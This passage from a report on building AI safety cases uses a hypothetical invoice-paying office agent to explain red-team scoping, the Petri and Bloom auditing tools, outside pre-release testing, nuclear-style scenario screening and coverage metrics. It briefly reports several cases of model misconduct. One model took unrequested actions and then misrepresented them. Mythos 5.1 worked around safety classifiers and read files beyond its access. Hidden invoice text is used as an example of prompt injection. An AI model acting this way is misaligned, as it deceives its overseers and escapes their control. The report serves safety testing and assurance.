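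| Time | Two weeks | A fraudster sends honest invoices for a year, then a forged one |
| What counts as a finding | A forbidden action that testers can repeat | A permitted action that does harm, or a failure that happens once in fifty attempts |

Each choice is sensible on its own. Nobody can attack a version that doesn't exist yet, and a maker worried about theft will hire people who understand theft. But a scenario has to get past all seven choices before anyone tests it. If each choice independently kept 80% of the scenarios that matter, the seven together would keep 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Real choices overlap, so the true figure could be much higher, but even a careful team could miss most of the scenarios that matter.

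Testers run a model with safeguards off to learn what it can do, and with them on to learn what a member of the public could get out of it. Developers keep several versions of a model for this purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions snapshots from different points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and says outside testers may get a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both.

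Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show why it helps red teams to have more than one version of a model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests for biological misuse on versions with full safeguards, with no biological safeguards, and with only the classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges) turned off. Every version with full safeguards refused all of one set of dangerous requests. With the classifiers off, the first version refused 2.1% of them, whereas earlier models in the same condition had refused them all. A team with access only to the version with full safeguards would not have noticed that the model itself had almost stopped refusing. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

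The results of the same test also depend heavily on what counts as a finding. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping. A strict grader might mark that as safe, but SecureBio notes that the help could still apply to harmful material.

### Targets, grids and surprises

Once the scope is settled, testers still have to decide where to search within it. In a targeted search, they follow a threat model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes a standard threat-modelling scheme that guides Microsoft's red team. The team attacks whole products, as a real attacker would, and not just the models inside them. For the office agent, the threat might be a fraudster who impersonates an approved supplier, and the testers could spend a week on different forgeries. A targeted search examines a threat in depth and produces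 results that bear directly on a claim in the safety case, but it does not test for threats that nobody has modelled.

A grid spreads the effort more evenly. The best-documented example is a Google DeepMind study from 2024. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, had a program write each tester's instructions by filling in up to five blanks:

- the rule that the tester should get the chatbot to break
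- how hard to push (low, medium or high)
- the use to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment
- a topic, which the tester chose before starting
- for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target, by race, gender or both

In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. Two other people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their rating. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read their reasons and gave another rating. Medical professionals and fact-checkers rated the conversations in their fields. For attacks on a particular group, the raters normally belonged to that group.

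The grid showed that the model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, although there was no significant difference between races or between genders taken separately. A simpler design would have missed this, and would also miss the office agent's failures that need two tools at once.

Ratings also depended on who gave them. Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, against 41% for other raters. For stereotypes the gap was 44% to 41%, which could easily be chance. (The paper gives the combined figure for other raters as 30% in one place and 39% in another. These cannot both be right, and neither fits with 41% on each rule.) Raters also disagreed about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rule, and whether a chatbot was to blame if the tester had tricked it. Overall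 agreement was 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. If raters disagree about what counts as a failure, two red teams could report different failure rates for the same behaviour.

The sample a grid needs grows quickly as attributes are added. Weidinger and colleagues explain that reliable results for every combination of two attributes require a sample that grows with the number of values of one multiplied by the number of values of the other. A grid for the office agent with ten tasks, eight kinds of sender and six sets of permissions has 480 combinations, and a study as large as STAR would try each about 17 times. With five languages as well, there would be 2,400 combinations and three or four attempts at each. Testers also have to keep all the instructions in mind, so STAR used only five blanks. It covered only English, and the groups it assigned were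 defined only by race and gender. Specialists may find such instructions a hindrance, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest letting them treat the grid as inspiration.

In an open-ended search, testers follow their curiosity. A tester might notice that the office agent has answered a supplier's automatic out-of-office message, and wonder what would happen if the supplier had an agent too. The two agents might exchange hundreds of emails overnight and agree on a refund. A threat model for theft would not lead testers to this scenario, and a grid would do so only if its designer had included other agents.

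In practice, curiosity tends to lead people to the same places. Weidinger and colleagues note that testers drift towards weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit, especially if they earn rewards for obvious harms. They compared STAR with two more open-ended exercises, one at Anthropic and one at DEF CON, and with conversations that real users of a Google DeepMind model had flagged as bad. Software sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 themes. The shares below come from its counts for eight of them, some combined in one row:

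| Theme | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime or malicious acts | 36% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Gender and race bias, racism | 6% | 3% | 42% | 4% |
| Passwords, personal and financial data | 3% | 25% | under 1% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | under 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |

STAR's testers focused on the areas their instructions specified. Conversations in the other two exercises also clustered, but around themes their organisers had not singled out. The paper says in one passage that STAR's conversations were less clustered than the others and in another that they were similarly clustered, so the safer conclusion is that a grid gives organisers more control over the search without making it narrower.

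The last column is more worrying than the study's intended comparison. Two themes, ordinary advice and computer work, make up 44% of real users' complaints, and all three red teams almost entirely missed them. Part of the gap has innocent explanations. STAR's testers could not upload files, the sorting may have picked up differences in writing style, and users can flag problems, such as a bad recipe, that no red team was looking for. But the gap still matters for an office agent, which will spend most of its time on advice and computer work.

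Each of the three approaches can catch some of what the others miss. The maker of the office agent could use targeted attacks for the payments it most fears losing, a modest grid to check that no tool or kind of user goes untested, and a few days of red teaming without instructions. Those days are the easiest to cut because nobody can say in advance what the testers will find.

### Models that test other models

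Human testers are slow, so developers increasingly have AI models do the searching. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a "seed", a short description of a situation. A seed for the office agent might read: "The agent handles payments for a small firm. During a routine batch, it finds emails suggesting that the manager is stealing. See what it does." An "auditor" model then invents the manager, writes the agent's instructions, plays the user and makes up the tools' outputs. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A "judge" model then scores the conversation.

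Anthropic reported that Petri's first trial ran 111 seeds on 14 models and brought out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Two auditors produced 362 conversations with each model, and three judges scored each conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best among the models of the time. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misrepresenting them when the simulated user asked about them.

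The current major version, Petri 3.0, comes with more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring scales, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. Anthropic has handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that outsiders will see its results as neutral. Anthropic says the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. An add-on called Dish runs the tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model would have in actual use.

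The auditor improvises, so it can find behaviour that the seed's author did not foresee, but it seldom departs far from the seed. The seeds added in January include agents colluding with one another, conflicts between professional duty and ethics, and private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing. These are good subjects, but they are the ones AI safety researchers think about, and someone in another line of work, such as a bookkeeper, would write different seeds.

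The choice of seeds also affects the scores. If two of the 181 seeds put a model in charge of payments, and it behaved as badly as possible in both (a score of 1) and perfectly in the rest (0), its average would be 2 ÷ 181, or about 0.01. Adding 18 more payment seeds with the same outcome would raise the average to 20 ÷ 199, or about 0.10, although the model hadn't changed. Anthropic calls the frequency of relevant seeds "largely arbitrary" and recommends using the scores mainly to compare models. A safety case that quotes a low average from Petri therefore needs to include the number of seeds that bear on its claims.

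A low score can also mean that the model didn't notice its opportunity to misbehave, and a reviewer who sees only the score can't tell whether it noticed and held back. When Anthropic rewrote the seeds to seem less like tests, the temptations appeared later and among more mundane material, and some models never noticed them.

Bloom, a companion tool, measures a behaviour that someone has already identified. A researcher describes the behaviour, and models then work out what it involves, write scenarios, act them out and score the results. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used it to test 16 models for four behaviours, including "delusional sycophancy" and sabotage, when instructed, during a long task. They ran three sets of 100 conversations per behaviour with each model, or 19,200 in all. The main result was the share of conversations that scored at least 7 out of 10 for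 the behaviour.

Bloom's developers tested it by instructing models to adopt ten odd traits and comparing them with the same models uninstructed. Bloom distinguished the two for nine traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the uninstructed model displayed just as much. The best judge model's scores correlated well (0.86) with human scores, though on only 40 conversations.

However, changing the model that writes the scenarios can change the test. In a test of political bias, Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model, while GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral. In another comparison, GPT-5 acted out the scenarios and barely brought out a trait called "increasing pep". The gap between instructed and ordinary models was about one point with GPT-5 and about six with the other models. A large set of conversations may also cover few scenarios. With Bloom's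 diversity setting at 0.2, a set of 50 conversations contains ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each. Gupta and colleagues advise always publishing the settings with the result.

Petri 3.0 includes Bloom, and users can write their own seeds as ordinary text files. The maker of the office agent could turn each loss scenario from its hazard analysis into a seed. The seed may not reveal much for the scenario in which someone changes a payment after the manager has approved it, because that fault lies in the payment software. If the auditor makes up the software's replies, the fault will appear only if the auditor happens to invent it. The maker has to test that scenario on the real payment software.

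### What outside testers had to work with

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself, according to the model's system card. The terms for outside testers vary a good deal. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received new versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. SecureBio therefore had 18 days, but only a week with the versions closest to the released model.

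METR assessed three Anthropic models in 2026 for their ability to automate AI research. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5, released in June, and found them too easy to put an upper limit on what the model could do. It said it would need to develop harder tasks to set a limit by testing alone. Reviewers therefore cannot use these results to support a claim that the model lacks some ability beyond those tasks.

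For its September review of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days of access to the model, including its visible reasoning. METR ran only a few tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Relying on Anthropic's information was probably sensible, since ten days would not have been enough to repeat 212 benchmarks. But it meant that METR's independent contribution was mostly its interpretation of the evidence.

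Outsiders may also test a different version from the one that goes on sale. METR (2026) published observations of an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2, dated 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model came out on 9 November. METR refers readers to a more recent assessment, which drew on much more inside information.

AISI has tested some models more deeply, but with their cyber safeguards switched off. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network built with no intentional way in. Both models broke into it. AISI warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where safeguards are on.

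Anthropic reportedly left AISI out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The system card for Mythos 5.2 again has a section on AISI's testing (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

Time limits affect the testers' tasks as well as their schedules. In one exercise for the Mythos 5.2 card, experts used the model on two research problems, with 16 people on each. Thirteen people on one problem and 14 on the other said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. This is better evidence about two days' work than about what a determined group could do in six months, or what happens once people learn to work around the model's weaknesses. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not crossed its next biological threshold, but doubts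 that this method would detect when a model does.

SecureBio, METR and AISI looked at biology, AI research and cyberattacks respectively, which developers' frameworks all single out. The maker of an office agent can use little of their work. The Mythos 5.1 card is more relevant because it includes outside red teaming for instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, and separate results for coding, computer use and browsing. The maker would still have to test its own product with the invoice containing white text.

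### Is it security theatre?

Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent exercises and the research literature and found that people use "red teaming" to describe very different activities. They accept that companies may do useful work in private, but they object that officials and companies present red teaming as a cure for every risk, which they say verges on "security theater". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that testers concentrate on technical flaws in models and neglect what cybersecurity has learned over decades.

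Without an agreed scope, a clean result is hard to interpret. "Our red team found no serious problems" could describe four specialists who spent two months testing with every safeguard off, or two interns who spent an afternoon using the chat window. The developer usually chooses the scope and can, without being dishonest, choose areas where it has already fixed problems. Even a diligent search can miss rare failures, a statistical problem that a later section covers.

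Red teaming can find problems and improve a product without an agreed scope, but that doesn't help a developer who wants to use the absence of findings as evidence in a safety case. A problem is informative whatever the scope was. SecureBio discovered that a model had nearly stopped refusing, without an agreed definition of red teaming, and OpenAI fixed the problem before release. Monitoring of Anthropic's own staff use likewise caught Mythos 5.1 in rare cases working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and an outside tester saw it read files that it should not have been able to reach.

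For a red team's failure to count as evidence, the developer has to say what the testers were trying to refute. If a skilled team spends two weeks trying to get a payment to the bank with details that the manager never approved, using the real software and all four tools, its failure is decent evidence that the system prevents such payments, but almost no evidence that the agent is safe in general. Published scopes also help. Feffer and Sinha offer a bank of questions for planning an exercise, testers can use a grid to record which combinations they tried, and SecureBio checks its work against AEF-1, a standard for transparent outside assessments. These let a reviewer see what the scope was, though they don't ensure that it was right.

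Reviewers can learn still more from the testers' working notes, including the leads they dropped, because a list of findings describes only where the search succeeded. It also takes little effort to ask the testers what they would have tried with another two weeks. They will usually have an answer ready, and it will list scenarios that the safety case has not covered.

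## Deciding which listed scenarios need evidence

Hazard analysis, safety frameworks and red teams can together produce far more scenarios than a developer can test. Someone therefore has to screen the list, deciding which scenarios need evidence and which the safety case may set aside, and recording the reasons. Nuclear engineers have had written procedures for this since the early 1980s. Some of the assumptions behind those procedures do not hold for AI agents, but much of the engineers' disciplined approach is worth borrowing.

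### Features, events and processes

Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, was the planned site of a repository for spent nuclear fuel until the American government stopped funding the project in 2010. Its analysts had to consider what might release radioactive material over many thousands of years. *Hazards and scenarios examined for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* (Rechard, Freeze and Perry, 2014) describes how they listed these possibilities and cut the list down.

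The analysts listed "features, events and processes" (FEPs). A feature is an object or condition, such as a fracture in the rock. An event is brief compared with the period under study, such as an earthquake, while a process lasts for much of that period, such as water seeping through the fractures. The analysts screened the FEPs before combining those that remained into scenarios, because the number of possible combinations would otherwise have been very large.

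The analysts began with 1,261 entries from an international database that the NEA, the OECD's nuclear agency, still maintains and last updated in 2024. Earlier reports on the site supplied another 292. Workshops and specialists then added 95, and the regulator's reviewers added eight. After merging overlaps, the analysts had 328 entries to screen for their assessment in 2000. By the 2008 licence application, the list had 374 entries, and they excluded 222 and kept 152.

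The method report, Sandia National Laboratories' *Features, Events, and Processes for the Total System Performance Assessment* (2008), allows three grounds for exclusion, any one of which is enough:

- The probability is too low. A tsunami cannot reach the interior of the continent, and very large meteors strike too rarely.
- The consequences are too small. A volcanic eruption far from the repository would not change the dose of radiation that people receive.
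- A regulation rules it out. For example, analysts had to assume that society and technology would stay as they were on the date of the application.

In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Limits on performance assessments* (2010) sets a numerical threshold for "too low". The assessment must leave out anything with less than one chance in 100 million a year of occurring, which is equivalent to one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years, or one in 100 over a million years. The same wording was in force in January 2025, according to FindLaw (2025). Analysts may also leave out more likely events if doing so would not significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years.

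Applying the cut-off took a lot of work. Seven fairly young volcanic cones stand within 50 km of the site. In the early 1980s, scientists estimated the yearly chance of a new eruption disrupting the repository at between one in 3 billion and one in 21 million. The cut-off lies inside that range, so volcanoes stayed on the list. Ten experts reassessed the estimate in 1996, and from 2004 the project surveyed and drilled for buried volcanoes.

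Even a far-fetched scenario could take years of work to dismiss. In 1988 a government geologist proposed that earthquakes had pumped groundwater up by hundreds of metres in the past and could do so again. Other scientists analysed mineral deposits, and their models showed that earthquakes would raise the water by less than 20 metres. A panel of 17 experts unanimously rejected the idea in 1992, but the project did not consider the matter closed until further dating of the minerals in 2001.

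The project had to give a written technical basis for every inclusion and exclusion, and the list had to stay open to new entries. The analysts also reversed some exclusions. In 2000 they left out earthquake damage to the waste containers, partly because the containers would hardly have corroded in the first 10,000 years and so would survive the shaking. By 2008 they had added it back to the analysis. An earthquake was unlikely to damage any particular container, but it would shake all 11,000 or so, which made damage to at least one of them much more likely.

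### Design-basis accidents and bounding scenarios

Reactor designers screen for a different purpose, which is to choose the "design-basis accidents" that the plant's safety systems must be able to handle. The choice was informal at first, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026). In the late 1940s, a committee under the physicist Edward Teller asked each planner to imagine the worst possible accident and design against it. The committee then tried to think of a worse one. Clifford Beck, a regulator, wrote in 1959 that an objective definition of a "credible" accident was "inherently impossible".

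Nuclear regulators began publishing lists of accidents in 1966. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now advises designers to start with a blank sheet instead, because people who start from a list tend to ask which entries apply rather than which are missing. Its newest rules classify event sequences as anticipated, unlikely or very unlikely, and also require designers to analyse at least one design-basis accident.

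Because a plant has so many possible faults, engineers group similar ones and analyse one severe "bounding" scenario for each group. If the plant can withstand that scenario, it should withstand the others in the group. *Geological Disposal GOSA Volume 3 Accident Safety Assessment*, from Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, takes this approach for a planned underground waste facility. It reduces a long list of faults to a representative set, based on what each fault requires of the design.

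It is hard to find a scenario that is worst in every respect. A large pipe break empties a reactor fastest, but a small leak can leave the pressure so high that pumps meant for the large break cannot force water in. Similarly, a forged invoice for £5,000, the most the office agent may prepare, would cost a firm more than one for £90, but a clerk will probably check the larger one more carefully. The maker needs to test both, because the larger forgery bounds the loss from a single payment and the smaller one is the better test of whether anyone notices.

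A safety case still covers accidents beyond the design basis. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, expects companies to consider "severe accidents", such as those that could expose people off the site to more than 100 millisieverts of radiation. Companies also need equipment and procedures to stop such accidents from getting worse or to limit the harm. Likewise, the maker of the office agent might decide it cannot design against criminals taking over its update server, but it could still keep a way to halt all payments within minutes.

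Regulators can also prescribe a severe scenario. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aircraft impact assessment*, certain applicants for reactor approvals must assess how the crash of a large commercial aircraft would affect their design, and include features to withstand it. They do not have to estimate how likely the crash is.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

Hardly anyone could apply a cut-off of one in 100 million to an agent, because the data do not exist. Geologists at Yucca Mountain could date eruptions going back more than a million years, but the maker of the office agent has at best a few months of pilot records. Even a long run of tests without a failure cannot show that the failure rate is anywhere near one in 100 million.

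The cut-off also needs a unit. If 50,000 firms each make 5,000 payments a year, an error that affects one payment in 100 million will still happen two or three times a year across all the firms. As with the 11,000 containers, an error that looks negligible for one firm may happen regularly for the maker.

Fraudsters, unlike earthquakes, look for the weakest check. Suppose the agent misreads one invoice layout in 10,000. That error rate may be acceptable for honest suppliers, but a fraudster who discovers a layout it misreads will use it every time and may sell it to others, so the failure rate for forged invoices could approach 100%.

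At Yucca Mountain, the analysts could leave out scenarios in which people drill into the repository on purpose. Sandia National Laboratories quotes the regulator's reasoning that such intruders would know the risks and would have chosen to take them. That reasoning doesn't apply to the office agent, because the firm bears the loss when the fraudster takes the money.

The maker also cannot assume that technology will stay the same. If the maker excludes a scenario because the agent cannot read handwriting, that reason may no longer hold after the next update.

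### Starting with severity

Without reliable estimates of how often a scenario would occur, a reviewer can start with what would happen if it did. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, provides some precedent. Under the draft, inspectors may concentrate on the hazard where it is high or where knowledge of the risk is uncertain.

For each scenario, the maker would estimate how large the loss could be, who would bear it, how many customers it could affect at once, and whether anyone could undo it in time. An employee can correct a wrong calendar entry in seconds, and a bank may be able to recall a payment within a few hours, but nobody can take back a confidential letter once an outsider has read it. Scenarios with large or irreversible losses should need evidence however unlikely they seem. If the maker has data on probability, it can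 use them to decide which of the other scenarios to test first.

A maker could still set a scenario aside for several reasons:

- Software enforces a limit that makes the scenario impossible.
- The loss is small and easy to repair.
- Tests of a bounding scenario cover it.
- Another named party has agreed to deal with it.

Each reason for setting a scenario aside needs support. Saying that software prevents the scenario requires checking the software, and saying that the customer deals with it requires confirming that the customer knows this. Small losses also have to be added up, since forty scenarios that each cost a firm £50 a year cost it £2,000 a year in total.

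A reason for excluding a scenario is better if it does not depend on the rest of the safety case. Rechard and colleagues discuss whether analysts may assume that an exclusion is correct, run the full assessment, and then use the results to confirm it. The Yucca Mountain project generally avoided this, partly because an exclusion tied to one version of the assessment may not hold for the next. "A clerk would notice" is fragile in a similar way, because it depends on the safety case's claim about how many errors clerks miss.

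The maker should therefore record, next to each reason for excluding a scenario, what would make that reason false. This could be a new model, tool, permission or type of customer, or a report that the scenario has happened. Someone also has to act on the record. The NRC recommends procedures for corrective action when earlier assumptions change or turn out to be wrong. For the office agent, the release software could block a model update until a named person has reviewed every exclusion that depends on the model.

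### How severe must a harm be?

Researchers disagree about how severe a harm must be before an AI safety case has to cover it. Clymer and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework that focuses on catastrophes, which they define as involving billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the same fault would then count or not depending on its scale.

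They use the example of goal misspecification, in which developers give a system a goal that differs from what the developers really want. They ask who decides when this becomes a hazardous event, and whether it does so only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, when someone can foresee a certain number of deaths, or when the system is superintelligent and scheming.

Suppose the maker trains the office agent to reduce the number of overdue invoices, and the agent learns to mark doubtful ones as paid. A florist using the agent might lose a few hundred pounds. If thousands of medical suppliers used it, some might run out of cash and stop delivering to hospitals. The fault would be the same in both cases, but only the second could reach the bar.

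The objection partly confuses a fault with the loss it leads to. A developer can set a high bar for losses and still record the fault as a hazard because of what it might cause elsewhere. A high bar, like a short list of risks, also saves scarce specialists' time. But using the bar to decide which reports to keep is dangerous. The florist's complaint may be the only early warning, and a developer who ignored every loss below a billion dollars would discard it. Developers would do better to keep a fault on the list however small the reported loss, and to decide how much evidence the safety case needs by how severe the fault's possible losses are.

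Feakins and colleagues say that the people affected, including regulators, users and developers, need to settle how much remaining risk they will tolerate. At present, developers mostly set that level themselves through the criteria in their safety frameworks, though they may not bear the loss. For example, if the office agent sent out the wrong bank details, customers would pay a stranger, and nobody asked those customers how much risk they would accept.

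### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law does not let a company ignore a risk just because it is small. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually speak of reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which the Office for Nuclear Regulation treats as the same test. A company has to keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, not just somewhat higher.

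Suppose phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details would take £300 of staff time a year at a typical firm and prevent £200 of expected losses. The calls would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. Under ALARP the firm would probably still have to make them, since a cost of 1.5 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. It would not have to hire another clerk for £25,000 a year to prevent a further £100 of losses, because that cost is 250 times the benefit. The Act sets no fixed ratio and covers health and safety rather than misdirected payments, but the maker could adopt the same test.

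ALARP also affects what a reviewer asks for. Feakins and colleagues explain that safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard before trying to reduce its likelihood or severity. The person or organisation responsible then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Even if nobody can estimate a figure like the £200 in the example, a reviewer can ask which cheap precautions the maker considered and why it rejected them.

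Feakins and colleagues also suggest that ALARP helps with existential risks, whose severity seems infinite, so that even a negligible probability would appear to make them unacceptable. It is hard to see how ALARP helps, because if the possible loss is infinite, no precaution is grossly disproportionate to it, and a developer would never be finished adding precautions. Someone first has to set a limit on the probability, as Buhl and colleagues did in their sketch of a safety case. ALARP can then determine how much further the developer should reduce the risk.

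### Four scenarios for the office agent

The maker of the office agent might record its decisions like this:

| Scenario | Decision | Reason | Evidence demanded | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster takes over a supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice with new bank details | Test, as the bounding scenario for forged invoices | The firm may not get its money back, and fraudsters will look for forgeries that work | A trial with forgeries for £90 and £5,000, in which staff have their normal workload and do not know that a trial is under way | A new model, a higher payment limit, or a successful forgery at any customer |
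| Hidden text in an invoice tells the agent to forward client letters to an outsider | Test | Nobody can take the letters back | Attacks on the complete product by a red team that can adjust the text after each attempt | A new model, a new tool that can send data out, or a new method of attack |
| The code runner opens a folder that contains the bank password | Withdraw the code runner's access to the firm's folders | The agent could release payments itself, and few jobs need a whole folder | A check that the code runner can open only the files that a person attaches to the job | A customer or a plug-in restores the access |
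| The agent sends a reminder to a customer who paid that morning | Set aside | An apology repairs the harm, and software allows only one reminder a week | No tests, but a count of complaints from the pilot | Reminders start to add late fees or lead to legal action |

The password scenario shows why withdrawing a permission can be better than testing the model. To keep the permission, the maker would have to show that the model will not open the folder and use the password, whatever the job and whoever wrote the instructions. It would also have to repeat the work after every update. Once the maker has withdrawn access, it has to show only that the file permissions block the model from the folder, which a technician could check in an afternoon.

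At Yucca Mountain, a design change could also remove a scenario from the list. When designers removed the bulkheads between the tunnels, the analysts deleted the entry about magma flowing through the bulkheads. For nuclear chain reactions in the waste, *Screening Analysis of Criticality Features, Events, and Processes for License Application* (2008) offers a choice between including a scenario in the assessment and changing the design until it meets the screening criterion.

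Withdrawing the access makes the agent less useful, because employees have to attach files one at a time. Some will get tired of this and attach a compressed copy of the whole folder, including the password. The maker should look for this habit during the pilot and put the scenario back on the list if the habit is common.

The maker can set the reminder scenario aside only while the agent does nothing more than send an email. If a customer connects the agent to a debt-collection service, the same mistake could damage someone's credit record. The maker would need to know about the connection to reopen the scenario, so the product should either report new connections or block them until the maker approves them.

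## Measuring coverage and estimating what has been left out

Once the maker of the office agent has screened its list of scenarios and tested those that need evidence, a reviewer will want to know how much of the list the tests cover and how many scenarios the list leaves out. Anyone with the list and the test records can work out the coverage. Nobody can count the missing scenarios, but reviewers can sometimes estimate their number from the pattern of what people have already found.

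### Coverage and completeness

*Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein, 2024) distinguishes coverage from completeness in automated driving. Coverage is the measurable extent to which a set of scenarios represents a defined range, so a developer can claim to have covered 80% of that range. Completeness is a yes-or-no property of the range itself. A set of scenario categories is sufficiently complete for a given use if it adequately captures every relevant driving situation.

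Suppose the office agent's maker has listed 50 scenarios and has evidence for 45, which is 90% coverage. A customer then reports that the agent sends out the firm's own invoices with the wrong bank details, a scenario nobody had listed. Adding it brings the list to 51 and lowers coverage to 88%, although the tests haven't changed. The list was already incomplete, but the 90% figure didn't show this because it counted only listed scenarios.

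Glasmacher and colleagues argue for completeness by breaking the claim into smaller ones and trying to prove each of them wrong. One claim was that their "base scenarios", each an interaction between the car and one other road user, cover everything that other road users do. To refute it, they searched recordings of 13,499 road users at four German junctions for a moment that fitted no base scenario. Their software found 59,253 base scenarios, and every second of the recordings contained at least one.

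The result holds only for those recordings, which Glasmacher and colleagues describe as far from complete for any reasonable operational design domain (ODD). It also depends on how they drew the categories, because a list with an "everything else" category will always pass this test. They therefore require a positive definition of each category and would not accept a division into "vehicles" and "non-vehicles" without further proof. A row for "other office tasks" in the office agent's list would have the same flaw. Glasmacher and colleagues add that a list can become incomplete later, for example when a new type of road user appears.

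In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of completeness. They use the word mainly to mean that a single scenario's description contains everything needed to simulate it, such as speeds and weather. A developer that calls its scenarios "complete" may mean only that each one is described in enough detail to simulate.

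### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

The car industry has a standard, ISO 21448, for harm that occurs although nothing in the car has broken, such as when low sun blinds a camera. As *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains, the standard classifies scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely. For the office agent, the four classes might include:

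| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The agent prepares the right payment for a routine invoice | The agent obeys hidden text in an invoice and forwards client letters |
| **Unknown** | The agent correctly reads an invoice layout that nobody thought to test | The agent puts the wrong bank details on the firm's own invoices, and nobody has noticed yet |

The developer tries to reduce the share of unsafe scenarios while keeping the product useful. It has to find an unsafe scenario before it can fix the fault or restrict the product.

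That search may never get far enough. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that the events that trigger failures may have a "heavy tail", meaning that a large share of the risk comes from many different events, each very rare. If 10,000 different triggers each affected one job in 10 million, together they would cause a failure in one job in 1,000, but finding and fixing one of them would remove only a ten-thousandth of the problem. Finding enough of them to be confident that the system is safe could then cost too much, even if the developer has fixed every hazard it knows about.

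Developers can search more systematically for conditions they have missed by looking for results that their model of the system fails to explain. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) did this for lidar in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*. Lidar is a laser scanner that sometimes fails to detect a vehicle. Two experts named the conditions they thought caused these misses, such as reflections or another object blocking the view. Software then estimated from recorded data how often misses occur under each combination of conditions, and flagged scenes with too many results that would be surprising if the experts were right.

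The experts examine each flagged scene. They may put it down to chance or notice a condition they had left out, such as dense traffic. If they find one, they add it to the model and check whether fewer scenes stand out. The office agent's maker could similarly predict misread invoices from their layout, length and language, then have someone read the ones where the prediction was badly wrong. But this works only for failures that someone has recorded. A payment to the wrong account will look like a success in the data if nobody notices the mistake.

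### A coverage figure from motorway traffic

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, measured coverage in drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. They treated about 110,000 vehicles, one at a time, as the car under test. Software sorted what happened around each car into ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in ahead. It found more than 200,000 scenarios. It also attached 18 tags to them, for details such as a truck nearby or a vehicle slowing down.

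One measure checks whether every tag occurs often enough in every category. Each of the 180 combinations of tag and category occurred at least ten times, so with a target of ten the coverage was 100%. Another checks whether each moment in the recordings belongs to at least one scenario, and only about 75% of moments did. In the rest, either there was no other vehicle or none was doing anything that the ten categories describe. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would have raised this figure to 100% too.

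A coverage figure therefore means little until the developer specifies what it is a percentage of. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp point out that two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", would cover every moment and could still miss important details. Software that detects scenarios where there are none also inflates the figure. The researchers learned more from the uncovered 25% than from the 100%, because it led them to a missing category. The maker of the office agent could do the same with its pilot records by calculating what share of jobs fit no listed scenario and reading the records of some of those jobs.

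### Covering pairs of conditions

The ODD for the office agent has eight attributes, such as tools, data and users. If the maker chooses five values to test for each, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. At one test a minute, day and night, covering them all would take about nine months.

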